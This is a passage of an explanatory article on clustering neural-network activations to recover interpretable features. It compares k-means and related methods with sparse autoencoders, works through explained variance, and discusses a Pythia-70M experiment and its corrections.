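# Clustering methods for recovering interpretable features from neural network activations: hard, soft and hierarchical

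## Activations, features and the ways of grouping them

Clustering sorts data into groups whose members resemble one another. Applied to a neural network, it groups the vectors of numbers that the network computes between input and output, in the hope that each group will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. It is used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained networks compute. The usual tool in that field is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks each vector into parts instead of grouping vectors together. Clustering is simpler and often needs much less computation, and researchers have recently returned to it to see how closely it can match the autoencoder's usefulness.

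### Activations as data

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives each token a vector of *d* numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and a feedforward block (also called an MLP) adds the result of a further computation on that vector alone. The running total is called the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position *i* and layer *l* in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Such a vector is an activation, which means the numbers the network holds at one layer for one input position.

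An activation belongs to a specific occurrence of a token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) gives the example "October was cold". The vector at the first position is treated as "October" at every layer, although its values change from layer to layer. Every other occurrence of "October" in a body of text has its own vector.

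To build a data set, a researcher picks a layer, runs the model over a lot of text and stores the vector at each position. These vectors form a table with *N* rows, one per activation, and *d* columns, one per dimension. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, stored about 7 million activations from 10,000 documents, taken at layer 11 of a small model, Pythia-410M. Its residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, so the table held roughly 7 billion numbers. Each row is a point in 1,024-dimensional space, and a clustering algorithm typically receives only these points, without the text or any labels. Someone then reads the passages behind each group and tries to name what they share.

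### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, and that a person can understand, such as the text being in French or the current token being a surname. This definition is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and committed to none. The first, "any function of the input", allows arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property people understand", excludes properties nobody understands yet. They leaned towards the third, a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably reserve a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Terms also vary between papers. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) call any single number in a layer's output a feature and keep "concept" for the human-readable property.

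A feature has to be something the model uses, and a group of activations can be easy to describe yet play no part in how the model computes its answer. Whatever a method returns is therefore only a candidate feature until someone tests whether the model uses it.

Much of the field assumes that features are directions in activation space. If feature *i* has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $s_i$, the activation is the sum $s_1W_1 + s_2W_2 + \dots$ over the features present. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. A network can therefore use almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

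"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated this with small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present with strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the two far ones. A ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the negative readings. The 0.31 remains as interference, which is tolerable as long as two features rarely occur together. The paper calls it "very unclear" what to generalise from toy models to real networks.

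Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. A neuron, in the strict sense, is one of the values inside a feedforward block just after its non-linear function. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

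Researchers disagree about how hard individual neurons are to interpret in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred feedforward neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, and that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined transcoders, which are learned sparse replacements for feedforward blocks. In late layers, more than half of the transcoder activity came from units that closely matched a single existing neuron. The old claim that neurons are unreadable therefore looks too strong. But neither result shows that the individual dimensions of the residual stream are meaningful. Applying an invertible linear transformation to that whole space, and undoing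 it in the weights that read from it, would give the same model with different axes. Since nothing in the architecture makes any one axis meaningful, finding structure in the residual stream requires another method.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, with slightly different symbols, an activation *x* becomes

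$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

The right-hand formula is the encoder. It takes the dot product of *x* with a learned vector $w_i$, adds a learned offset $c_i$ and sets negative results to zero, which gives the strength $f_i(x)$ of latent *i*. The left-hand formula is the decoder, which multiplies each strength by a learned direction $v_i$ and adds the results to a constant vector *b*. The number of latents *M* is usually much larger than *d*.

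Without a constraint, the network could use all its latents for every activation, which would make the result impossible to interpret. Training therefore minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Templeton and colleagues weight each strength by the length of $v_i$, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking its strengths and lengthening its directions. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, setting the rest to zero.

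L0 is the number of latents that are non-zero for one activation. If a dictionary has six latents and an activation receives the code (0, 2.1, 0, 0, 0.4, 0), its L0 is 2 and its reconstruction is $b + 2.1v_2 + 0.4v_5$. A code with an L0 of 1, such as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), is a single-latent code. The clustering algorithm k-means gives every activation a code of this kind. By contrast, the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions recovered at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

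*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists among the field's negative findings the question of whether the learned directions recover the model's own features or mixtures of them. Reconstruction also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted a 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4, and the model's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Adding more latents could reduce the loss, but in the limit each data point would have its own latent, and the dictionary would explain nothing about the model.

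### Taking apart and grouping

An SAE breaks an activation into parts that add up to it, while clustering groups the activation with others that resemble it. For the token "Paris" in a French court ruling, an SAE might return three parts, for city names, French text and legal text. Clustering might group the activation with those for "Paris" in all sorts of documents, or with those for other cities in other French rulings, depending on which differences between the vectors are largest. Neither result can be converted into the other. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, points out that an activation can lie near region A and near region B without being the sum of A and B.

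Grouping assumes less than an SAE about how features combine. An SAE represents each activation as a sum of a few directions. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) argue that this scatters any concept with several dimensions, or with a curved shape, over many separate latents, and that the dictionary doesn't record that those latents belong together. A single region can contain the whole concept. But grouping assumes that distance between activations tracks similarity of meaning, and this assumption needs as much checking as the SAE's.

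*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes ACE, a 2019 method for image recognition networks. ACE cuts images into patches, clusters the network's activations for those patches, and treats each cluster as a concept, with the cluster's centre as its vector.

Clustering methods differ in how many clusters an activation can belong to, whether membership is yes-or-no or weighted, and whether clusters are nested. Hard clustering puts each activation in exactly one cluster. K-means assigns it to whichever of *K* clusters has the nearest mean. Leader clustering adds it to an existing cluster if it is within a set distance of that cluster's representative, and otherwise starts a new cluster with the activation itself as the representative. Hierarchical clustering nests small clusters in larger ones. For example, a cluster of French surnames might sit inside a cluster of surnames.

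Soft clustering gives each activation a weight for every cluster, and the weights sum to one. In an early example from language, the 1997 thesis *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* clustered the 64 nouns that appeared most often as objects of the verb "fire" in a year of newswire text. "Rocket" was close to two cluster centres and had a high probability of belonging to each. Gaussian mixtures and mixtures of factor analyzers both assign such weights to an activation, and mixtures of factor analyzers also give its position within a cluster.

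Soft weights are easy to misread because equal weights on two clusters may only reflect uncertainty about which one is right. Two active latents in an SAE, by contrast, are read as two features that are both present. Codes with several active clusters are meant to be read in the same way, with clusters in place of latents.

| Method | Clusters or latents per activation | Membership | Arrangement |
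|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, leader clustering | one | yes or no | flat |
| Hierarchical clustering | one at each level | yes or no | nested |
| Gaussian mixtures, mixtures of factor analyzers | all, to some degree | weights that sum to one | flat |
| Codes with several active clusters | several | yes or no, or strengths | flat |
| Sparse autoencoder | several | strengths with no fixed sum | flat |

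### Centring and scaling

All of these clustering methods depend on some measure of closeness, and such measures can work poorly on raw activations. A common one is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, but *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports an average cosine of roughly 0.6 between the activations for randomly chosen words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and nearly 1 in the last layer.

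Activations have high cosine similarity to one another because they all share a large offset. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each activation as a fixed vector *μ* plus individual noise. In this model, an average cosine of 0.6 means the shared part is about 1.2 times as long as the individual part, so most of the similarity does not depend on the input.

The remedy is to subtract the mean of the data set, which is called centring. Suppose a data set with mean (10, 0) contains the activations (11, 2) and (12, −1). Their dot product is 130 and their lengths are 11.18 and 12.04, so their cosine is 0.97 and they appear to point in nearly the same direction. After centring they become (1, 2) and (2, −1), whose dot product and cosine are both 0, so their deviations from the mean are perpendicular.

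Centring doesn't change the straight-line distance between two activations, because it subtracts the same vector from both. The two activations here are 3.16 apart before and after. Centring does affect cosine similarity and any method that first scales vectors to unit length. Scaling helps when activations point the same way but differ in length. For example, centring turns a third activation, (13, 6), into (3, 6), which points the same way as (1, 2) but is three times as long. By straight-line distance, (1, 2) is 4.47 from (3, 6) and only 3.16 from the perpendicular (2, −1), so a clustering algorithm would tend to pair the wrong two. Once scaled to unit length, (1, 2) and (3, 6) coincide. Between unit vectors, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two measures always agree on which neighbour is nearest.

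Rumbelow applies both steps, with

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a-\mu}{\|a-\mu\|},$$

where *μ* is a centre estimated from a sample of activations. Scaling throws away length, which is a loss if length carries the strength of a feature. Templeton and colleagues avoided that loss for their SAEs by multiplying all activations by one common number, which keeps the relative lengths intact.

The effect of centring depends on the model. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found a substantial shared offset in GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but a much smaller one in Llama-2, so it helps to measure the average cosine similarity of random pairs first. The offset may also be concentrated in very few dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) studied four older language models and found a layer in which one of 768 dimensions contributed 88% of the expected cosine similarity. If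 such a dimension also has high variance, it will still dominate after centring, but dividing each dimension by its standard deviation helps.

*Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis* (2025) ran k-means on activations from speech models and found cosines of around 0.6 between the cluster centres without preprocessing. Preprocessing made the centres nearly perpendicular. However, better-separated centres do not guarantee better clusters. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites work showing that spreading text embeddings more evenly did not necessarily improve clustering, and other work that found a trade-off between even spread and clustering quality.

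## K-means as a code with one active latent

K-means takes *N* activations and a number *K*, which the user chooses, and divides the activations into *K* clusters. Each cluster has a centroid, the mean of the activations in it. The algorithm tries to make the total squared distance between activations and their centroids as small as possible. With $C_k$ for the activations in cluster *k* and $m_k$ for its centroid, the quantity to minimise is

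$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{x \in C_k} \|x - m_k\|^2 .$$

There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the usual algorithm starts from a guess and improves it. It picks *K* starting centroids, for example *K* random activations, and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Assign each activation to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it.

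Neither step can increase *W*. The first step moves an activation to another cluster only if that cluster's centroid is closer. The second moves each centroid to the mean of its cluster, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the cluster's members. The algorithm therefore converges, but only to a local minimum (*k-means*, EPFL teaching notes).

Suppose there are four activations, at (0, 0), (0, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 2), and *K* is 2. If the starting centroids are (3, 0) and (3, 2), the first step groups the two lower points together and the two upper points together. The centroids are already at the means of those pairs, so the algorithm stops, with *W* = 36. Grouping the points into a left pair and a right pair would have given *W* = 4. To guard against this, people usually run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest *W*. Repeated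 runs are practical because one pass over a million 512-dimensional activations with 16,384 clusters takes about 8 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor does in seconds.

### One latent with a coefficient of 1

A sparse autoencoder tries to solve a general problem called dictionary learning. The aim is to minimise $\|X - DA\|_F^2$, the sum of squared errors over all entries, where the columns of *X* are the activations, the columns of *D* are the dictionary vectors and the columns of *A* are the coefficients.

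K-means solves this problem with each column of *A* restricted to one non-zero entry, which equals 1. Multiplying *D* by such a column picks out one dictionary vector. The error for an activation is then its squared distance from that vector, and the total is *W*. *Regularized Residual Quantization* (2017) writes the restriction on a column *α* as $\|\alpha\|_0 = \|\alpha\|_1 = 1$. The L0 condition allows only one non-zero coefficient, and the L1 condition makes its size 1 (its sign is taken to be positive). *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) calls this "an extreme case of dictionary learning".

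K-means alternates between finding the codes with the dictionary fixed and finding the dictionary with the codes fixed. *Dictionary learning of sound speed profiles* (2016) describes K-SVD, an algorithm for codes with several active entries, as an attempt to generalise this alternation.

K-means can even use the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|x-m_k\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\left(m_k\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_k\|^2\right).$$

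The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every cluster, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest value in the brackets. That value is a dot product plus an offset, which is what an SAE encoder computes before its ReLU, here with weights $w_k = m_k$ and offset $c_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|m_k\|^2$. K-means then sets the largest of these values to 1 and the rest to 0.

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where the offsets are free. A TopK SAE with one active latent also divides the space into regions, one per latent. It assigns each input $x$ to the latent with the smallest $\|x - w_k\|^2 - \alpha_k$, where $\alpha_k = 2c_k + \|w_k\|^2$ is a bonus for that latent. When all the bonuses are equal, the boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring vectors, as in k-means. Increasing one latent's bonus expands its region into its neighbours' regions.

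### What a free coefficient adds

A top-1 SAE (a TopK SAE with one active latent) also lets the coefficient vary. The last section used the centred activations (1, 2) and (3, 6), which point the same way but differ in length. If k-means puts them in one cluster, the centroid is (2, 4) and each activation has a squared error of 5. A dictionary with one vector of length 1 in that direction reproduces both exactly, with coefficients of about 2.24 and 6.71. K-means would need two clusters to do as well, and its output would not indicate that the two clusters represent the same thing at different strengths.

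Signal processing has long had a version of this called gain-shape vector quantisation, where the gain is a vector's length and the shape is its direction. *Dictionary Learning for Robotic Grasp Recognition and Detection* (2016) describes the procedure. The data vector's dot product is taken with every dictionary vector, the dictionary vector with the largest absolute value is kept, and that dot product becomes the coefficient. Because the choice ignores the sign, (1, 2) and (−1, −2) would share a latent even though they point in opposite directions. An SAE with a ReLU avoids this by ruling out negative coefficients.

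In principle, a top-1 SAE can always do at least as well as k-means. Given any k-means solution and a small positive *ε*, the SAE can set $w_k = \varepsilon m_k$ and $c_k = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon\|m_k\|^2$. The latent with the largest value is still the one with the nearest centroid, and its strength is close to 1. As *ε* shrinks, the SAE's output approaches that of k-means. So if a trained top-1 SAE reconstructs the same activations noticeably worse than k-means with the same number of clusters, training has missed a better solution.

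Some researchers deliberately use SAEs as clustering algorithms. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on activations for whole sentences of a model's reasoning, with a small dictionary and few active latents. The dictionary size set the number of reasoning mechanisms the researchers expected to find, and the number of active latents limited how many could occur in one sentence. The paper describes the result as "effectively" a subspace clustering method, which groups points by the line or plane they lie near.

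### How long the codes are

Measured by L0, k-means is 64 times sparser than an SAE with 64 active latents. The gap in how much information their codes carry is about as large, and it's easier to see in bits.

With 16,384 clusters, the number of a cluster takes 14 bits, because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. An SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 of them active can choose among

$$\binom{16384}{64} \approx 10^{180}$$

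sets of latents. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 600, so naming the active latents takes about 600 bits. Storing each strength with 8 bits adds another 512. The whole code is then roughly 80 times as long as the k-means code, though still much shorter than the activation itself, which takes 8,192 bits if it has 512 dimensions at 16 bits each.

The gap grows with the size of the dictionary. With 34 million latents, as in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, a cluster number would take 25 bits, whereas naming 300 active latents would take about 5,500. In practice the SAE's code could be a little shorter, because 65% of its latents were "dead", meaning that they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

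When k-means and an SAE have dictionaries of the same size, the SAE can use far more bits to encode each activation. We would expect it to reconstruct better, so it would be surprising if the two did equally well. The comparison should therefore measure how much the extra bits reduce the reconstruction error.

### Explained variance

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the activations' variance around their mean *μ* that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ recovers:

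$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|x_n - \mu\|^2}.$$

For k-means, the numerator is *W*. In the example with four activations, the denominator is 40, so the good division explains 90% of the variance and the bad one 10%. The explained variance is always 0% with one cluster and 100% with one cluster per activation, so an explained-variance figure for k-means means little without the numbers of clusters and activations.

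Leaving out the *μ* in the denominator inflates the result, because the offset that activations share then counts as variance. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found a dominant mean direction in every layer and model it examined. If the average cosine similarity between activations is 0.6, as in the middle layers of GPT-2, a reconstruction that returned the same vector for every input would score about 60%.

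People also average the errors in different ways. The formula above divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean. SAELens and SAEBench, a software library and a benchmark for SAEs, divide each activation's squared error by its own squared distance from the mean, then average the ratios. Suppose two activations have squared distances of 1 and 100 from the mean, and squared errors of 0.5 and 10. The first method gives 90% and the second 70%, because the second gives the activation near the mean as much weight as the distant one. This difference matters for the best-known comparison of k-means with SAEs.

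### The experiment on Pythia-70M

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, published that comparison on the forum LessWrong in *StefanHex's Shortform*. SAEs can compress 512 dimensions into about 100 active latents and still recover most of the variance, which he had taken as fairly solid evidence for superposition. He then considered whether the activations might just form clumps that SAEs exploit. If so, a clustering algorithm should do about as well.

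He tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using SAEs from the SAEBench suite. He took activations from layers 3 and 4 on 128-token stretches of web text and ran k-means with about 4,000 and about 16,000 clusters to match the SAEs' dictionary sizes. He fitted each version once on 100,000 activations and once on a million.

K-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance. The SAEs often explained more than 90%, though the more basic ones did no better than k-means. Reusing the centroids as the dictionary of a top-1 SAE, which lets the coefficient vary, helped slightly. To get a comparison that used more than one latent, Heimersheim also ran principal component analysis (PCA) before clustering. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance. The combination did about as well as the basic SAEs.

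He looked informally at the passages behind some clusters, and they seemed to share related words or contexts, much like the passages behind good SAE latents. He concluded that the result was evidence neither for SAEs nor against them. The figures for clustering and for SAEs lay roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so k-means, with its one active latent, looked like the low end of the same curve.

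That interpretation seems right. A code of 12 to 14 bits recovered most of the variance, and the hundreds of additional bits in an SAE's code went towards the rest. Heimersheim also warned that the SAEs may have been weak, since they were the best he could find for a model of about that size. With 100,000 activations and 16,000 clusters, the average cluster had only about six members, so its centroid was a noisy estimate.

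He described it as a weekend experiment and had not vetted it to the standard of a paper. He posted it before the SAEBench paper came out in 2025.

### The correction and the replies

The first version made the stronger claim that k-means explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match it. Josh Engels tried to reproduce this on Pythia and got 60%. He noticed that Heimersheim had forgotten to subtract the mean. With Heimersheim's formula, Engels got 72%, still below the published figure.

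Subtracting the mean changed Heimersheim's numbers by only 3% to 8%. His bigger mistake was to calculate the k-means figures with one definition of explained variance and copy the SAE figures from a website that used the other. He later wrote that this had given him "nonsense results". The range of 72% to 87% comes from the corrected comparison, which uses the same definition for both.

Engels also ran a check on GPT-2, with 3,072 clusters, four for each of its 768 dimensions. K-means recovered about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active latents about 95%, which cuts the unexplained share from 13% to 5%. He warned readers to treat this comparison with caution, but it fits the Pythia result. In an earlier attempt on GPT-2, he had found that a TopK SAE needed only four active latents to match k-means. If that holds up, one cluster chosen from thousands recovers about as much variance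 as four active latents.

Andrew Mack replied that the equivalence between k-means and a code with an L0 of 1 was well known in work on sparse coding. He also asked whether the comparison was fair, since k-means might have made several passes over the data and the SAEs only one.

Heimersheim then ran k-means on random Gaussian data and reported in a reply that it explained 70% to 85% of the variance there too. If that were right, the Pythia figures would not be evidence about language models. But he had not checked the code and told readers not to trust the result.

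There is good reason to follow that advice, at least if the random data had the same variance in every direction. Information theory limits how well any code can describe such data. With *B* bits and *d* dimensions, the explained variance on new samples can't exceed

$$1 - 2^{-2B/d}.$$

For 14 bits and 512 dimensions this is under 4%. Scoring the clusters on the same points that formed them would raise the figure, because clusters of six points partly fit the noise, but it would stay far below 70%. Random data could reach 70% only if most of its variance lay in a few directions. For example, 14 bits can explain 72% of the variance in Gaussian data if that variance is spread equally over about 15 directions. Random data with the same uneven variances as real activations might well be this concentrated.

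### Why high explained variance is weak evidence for features

The same calculation shows that 72% to 87% is not a sign that k-means had found features. The result does mean that Pythia's activations are far from evenly spread, but a smooth cloud with no clumps would also give a high figure if it were long in a dozen directions and thin in all the others. K-means would cut that cloud into cells whose borders would depend as much on the starting centroids as on the model.

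K-means can also reconstruct data well without identifying its underlying structure. Explained variance is 1 minus *W* divided by a constant, so k-means directly optimises it by minimising *W*. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) notes that when data are spread uniformly over their domain, a dictionary of randomly sampled data points is already a good enough approximation. Such a dictionary gives low error without any optimisation because it covers the space.

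Explained variance is also insensitive to rare features. Suppose a feature occurs in one activation out of a thousand, and its contribution there has a squared length equal to the average squared distance from the mean. Missing it completely would lower explained variance by only about 0.1 percentage points, even though the feature could matter a great deal for the model's behaviour in the passages where it occurs.

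The best direct evidence concerns SAEs, but it applies to anyone who relies on explained variance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data from known features. Three of the four kinds of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. On real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions in which either the directions or the activation patterns were random. The random versions scored nearly as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on a test that edited the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). So some tests that people use to supplement explained variance have a similar weakness.

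Making a code more accurate can make it harder to interpret. Budd and colleagues found that if an autoencoder may use a separate linear formula in each region of the space, the one with the lowest error resembles k-means with a separate PCA in each cluster. In a small test on 100 points from three clusters in the plane, k-means with one principal component per cluster had the lowest error, followed by the SAE and then plain k-means. But with a separate PCA, each cluster has its own directions, so the first coefficient in one cluster is unrelated to the first coefficient in another. An SAE is less accurate than this method, but each of its latents can keep the same meaning everywhere.

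In defence of SAEs, Heimersheim said that variance explained might matter less than how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. He suggested, without testing it, that SAEs could do much better than k-means by that standard even if the two explain similar shares of the variance, because a small error in the wrong direction can make the predictions much worse.

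### Earlier proposals and a larger model

Clustering activations instead of decomposing them had come up on the same forums before. *How are activations in a transformer clustered together*, a post from December 2023, proposed picking any activation, finding those closest to it in Euclidean distance, and working out its meaning from what their texts have in common.

Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, had proposed something closer to the experiment on Pythia. Heimersheim learned of the proposal only after he had done the work, and credited Casper in his post. Casper's proposal went beyond plain k-means to include hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which builds a tree by merging similar clusters, and a probabilistic algorithm. Unlike k-means, a tree doesn't force the user to settle on a single *K*, and a probabilistic method can give an activation that lies between two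 clusters a probability of belonging to each. Heimersheim said he was excited to see someone try these more advanced methods.

*Unsupervised Feature Discovery via Simple Clustering* (2026) appears to be the closest follow-up on a larger model. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. The paper doesn't report explained variance, so it isn't a replication, but it tests the clusters in two other ways. The method centred a million activations from layer 20, scaled them to unit length and ran k-means with 64 clusters, which it later split into 2,048.

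In the first test, another language model saw two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. This judge identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With SAE latents in place of clusters, its accuracy was about 79%. However, according to the post, the test gave clustering an advantage. With 64 clusters, the 20 snippets were the best 0.01% of those available for each cluster, whereas the SAE snippets were about half of those available for each latent and so included many weak examples.

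The second test changed the model's activations while it was running. The prompt ended with the start of a Java import statement, "import java". The experimenter replaced the last activation with one at the same distance from the mean, but in the direction of the centroid of a cluster for the token "org" in such statements. The model then continued as if the prompt had ended in "org". In a second example, a centroid for full stops made the model start a new sentence in the middle of an old one. *Unsupervised Feature Discovery via Simple Clustering* gives only these two examples, but they show the model responding to a centroid, which explained variance can't show.

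Both cases concern which token the model has just read, and k-means may work best for features of this kind. A commenter on Heimersheim's post suspected that small models mostly have features tied to individual tokens, which a single cluster can capture. The commenter expected many activations in larger models to belong to several clusters at once.

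## What happens when several features are present at once

If many activations in larger models carry several features at once, as that commenter expected, k-means still has to assign each activation to a single cluster. The clusters reflect different features depending on how much each feature contributes to the activation. Rumbelow describes this effect in words for a token that carries a colour, a language and a grammatical role. Adding numbers to this example lets us work out which clusters form.

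### Colour, language and grammatical role

Suppose that the activation at every colour word is

$$x = 4c_i + 2l_j + g_k,$$

where $c_i$ is one of ten colour vectors, $l_j$ is one of two language vectors and $g_k$ is one of five vectors for grammatical roles. All 17 vectors are orthonormal, which means that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The colour, language and role are independent of each other, and within each group all values are equally likely.

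If three features have 10, 2 and 5 possible values, a code that adds vectors together needs a dictionary of 10 + 2 + 5 = 17 vectors, with three active at a time. A single-latent code that reproduces every activation exactly needs a cluster for each of the 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 combinations. Both codes distinguish the same 100 possibilities, so both take about 6.6 bits, but the gap between their dictionary sizes grows quickly as features are added. A fourth feature with ten values would raise the 17 vectors to 27 and the 100 clusters to 1,000.

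With fewer than 100 clusters, k-means has to ignore some differences, and it minimises its error by ignoring the small ones. The colour part of the activation always has a squared length of 16. Its mean over the ten colours has 0.4 in each colour direction, so the mean's squared length is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. The variance is the difference, 14.4. In general, a feature with weight *a* and *n* equally likely values contributes

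$$a^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right),$$

which gives 4 × ½ = 2.0 for language and 1 × ⅘ = 0.8 for grammatical role. The three parts are independent, so their variances add up to a total of 17.2.

Ten clusters, one per colour, recover all of the colour variance and nothing else, or 84% of the total variance (14.4 / 17.2). Twenty clusters can also separate each colour by language, recovering 95% (16.4 / 17.2).

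| Clusters | What they separate | Explained variance | Gain per extra cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0% | – |
| 10 | colour | 84% | 9.3 points |
| 20 | colour and language | 95% | 1.2 points |
| 100 | colour, language and role | 100% | 0.06 points |

With twenty clusters, French is split across ten of them, one for each colour, so no cluster stands for French itself, despite a high score of 95%. With 100 clusters, the nouns are spread over twenty of them. With only ten, the clusters no longer distinguish the languages, because each centroid averages over them. The centroid for red, for example, is $4c_{\text{red}} + l_1 + l_2$ plus a fifth of each role vector.

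A partition therefore separates the heaviest feature first, and separating each lighter one multiplies the number of clusters. The heaviest feature here is the one that gains the most variance per cluster. This favours features with few values, which take few clusters to separate. With two clusters, splitting by language recovers 2.0 of the variance, whereas splitting the colours into two groups recovers 1.6. If all three weights were equal, using ten clusters to separate the ten combinations of language and role would recover more variance (59%) than using them to separate the ten colours (41%).

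Rumbelow tried a similar case on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, with Exemplar Partitioning, a form of leader clustering that groups activations into regions around observed examples. Each of 300 prompts consisted of a number and two different colours, such as "40 (blue) red", and the method clustered the activations at the last token. At a coarse setting, it returned three regions that matched the three final colours exactly. At a finer setting, it returned seven regions that matched the six ordered pairs of colours almost exactly. When yellow appeared only in brackets, it never had its own region, but at a finer setting its presence split both the red region and the blue region in two.

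Increasing the number of regions from seven to 29 reduced the match with the colour pairs from 0.99 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 means exact agreement. The distances to the regions kept some of the information that the region number lost. With three regions, the nearest region always corresponded to the final colour and the second nearest to the colour in brackets.

Features in real activations probably have more even weights than in the worked example. On ordinary text, 203 of Rumbelow's regions explained only 50% to 53% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, even with a free coefficient for each activation. This would be consistent with many features having comparable weights, in which case the number of cells would grow rapidly before any one feature stood out.

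### One concept in several clusters

In a discussion of Exemplar Partitioning on LessWrong, a commenter worried that a concept such as happiness could be split across regions. One region might contain activations that combine happiness with yellow and sunshine, and another might contain those that combine it with delicious food. Each region would separate happy text from sad text, but neither would contain all the activations that involve happiness, so anyone who monitored only one would miss the rest.

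Rumbelow replied that the model might have learned two separate representations of happiness. If so, a method that merged them would return a feature that looks better to people than the ones the model has. The commenter agreed this was possible, but answered that sparsity only requires few features to be active for each input, not that people find those features natural.

The clusters could look the same whether the model has one feature for happiness or separate representations of it for sunshine and food, but the differences between their centroids are more informative. In the worked example, subtracting the centroid for red in English from the one for red in French gives $2(l_{\text{French}} - l_{\text{English}})$, and every other colour gives the same vector. If happiness is one feature, the difference between happy and sad text should likewise be about the same for sunshine as for food.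 If the model has two representations, the two differences should point in different directions. One could also test this by adding the difference measured on sunshine to activations about food and checking whether the output becomes happier. Rumbelow suggests labelling regions in a related way, by subtracting a region's nearest neighbours from it and interpreting what remains, but leaves this for future work.

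### Sums can also turn into combinations

Seventeen latents in a sparse autoencoder would reproduce the worked example exactly, but the usual training penalty, on the sum of the latents' strengths, can be lower for a different set of latents.

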